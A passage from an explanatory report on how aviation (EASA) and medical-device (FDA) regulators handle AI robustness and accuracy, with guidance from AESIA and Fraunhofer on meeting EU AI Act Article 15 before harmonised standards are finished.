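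The concept paper is non-binding guidance. In November 2025, EASA published a first proposal for formal specifications on trustworthy AI and asked for comments. The industry bodies EUROCAE, in Europe, and SAE International, in the United States, have been preparing a joint standard, known as ED-324 or ARP6983, on developing and certifying machine learning for aircraft.

For medical devices, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has binding rules for some narrow categories of product. When it authorised IDx-DR in 2018, it created a category for software that diagnoses disease from images of the retina. Makers of such software must provide:

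- sensitivity, specificity and the predictive values for each condition that the software reports
- clinical tests under the expected conditions of use
- a confidence interval for every measure
- a justification if the analysis treats several images of one patient as independent
- a discussion of how results vary with the person taking the picture and with the camera

The last item is a very short list of perturbations, but it fits the product well because inexperienced photographers had contributed to IDx-DR's weaker results in clinics. The rule on images from one patient addresses related samples, which general standards often overlook. The category's rules set no minimum sensitivity, and the trials of IDx-DR and AEYE-DS used different goals.

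In January 2025 the FDA published more general draft guidance, covering all medical devices that use AI. Its recommendations include reporting performance for relevant subgroups of patients.

The two sectors support part of what Tamponi and colleagues propose. A rule for one kind of product can name, in a sentence, conditions that a general standard would not mention. But neither sector has an exhaustive list of perturbations or a fixed threshold for models. Aviation authorities limit the failures of the whole system and leave engineers to work out what this means for the model. The FDA specifies the evidence and judges whether the results are good enough for the intended use. Both approaches depend on an expert authority that examines products before they are sold. Many Annex III systems will not be examined this way, because their developers may assess compliance themselves. Those developers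 need detailed standards more than aircraft makers do.

### Working without a finished standard

Some public bodies have published advice for developers who cannot wait for harmonised standards. Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA, has a guide with practical recommendations on robustness. It is not legally binding, and AESIA presents it as support until those standards are ready. A developer who follows it does not gain the presumption of conformity, but would have documents to show an inspector who asks how the company dealt with Article 15.

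AESIA planned to revise its guide after the 2026 amendment. An edition written before the amendment cites part 2 of EN 18229 as a particularly important reference for accuracy and robustness, but part 2 is now a standard on transparency. Developers should check for a newer edition of the guide and look for parts 4 and 5 of the standard instead.

*Article 15*, by the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, includes a checklist for assessors. Under this checklist, an assessor can answer yes or no to whether a company has documented its error rates and completed robustness tests under difficult conditions. The assessor must judge from the context whether the accuracy thresholds suit the intended use and whether the tests cover all relevant scenarios.

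A company could satisfy every yes-or-no item on a checklist with a poor test. A recruitment tool might have a complete report showing that its scores don't change when a CV uses a different font, even though nobody tested it on CVs from people who took five years off to raise children. To judge the report, an assessor needs to know which CVs the tool will receive and why the company chose to test those changes. Developers can prepare now by recording the source of each perturbation and threshold, who approved it and which alternatives they rejected.
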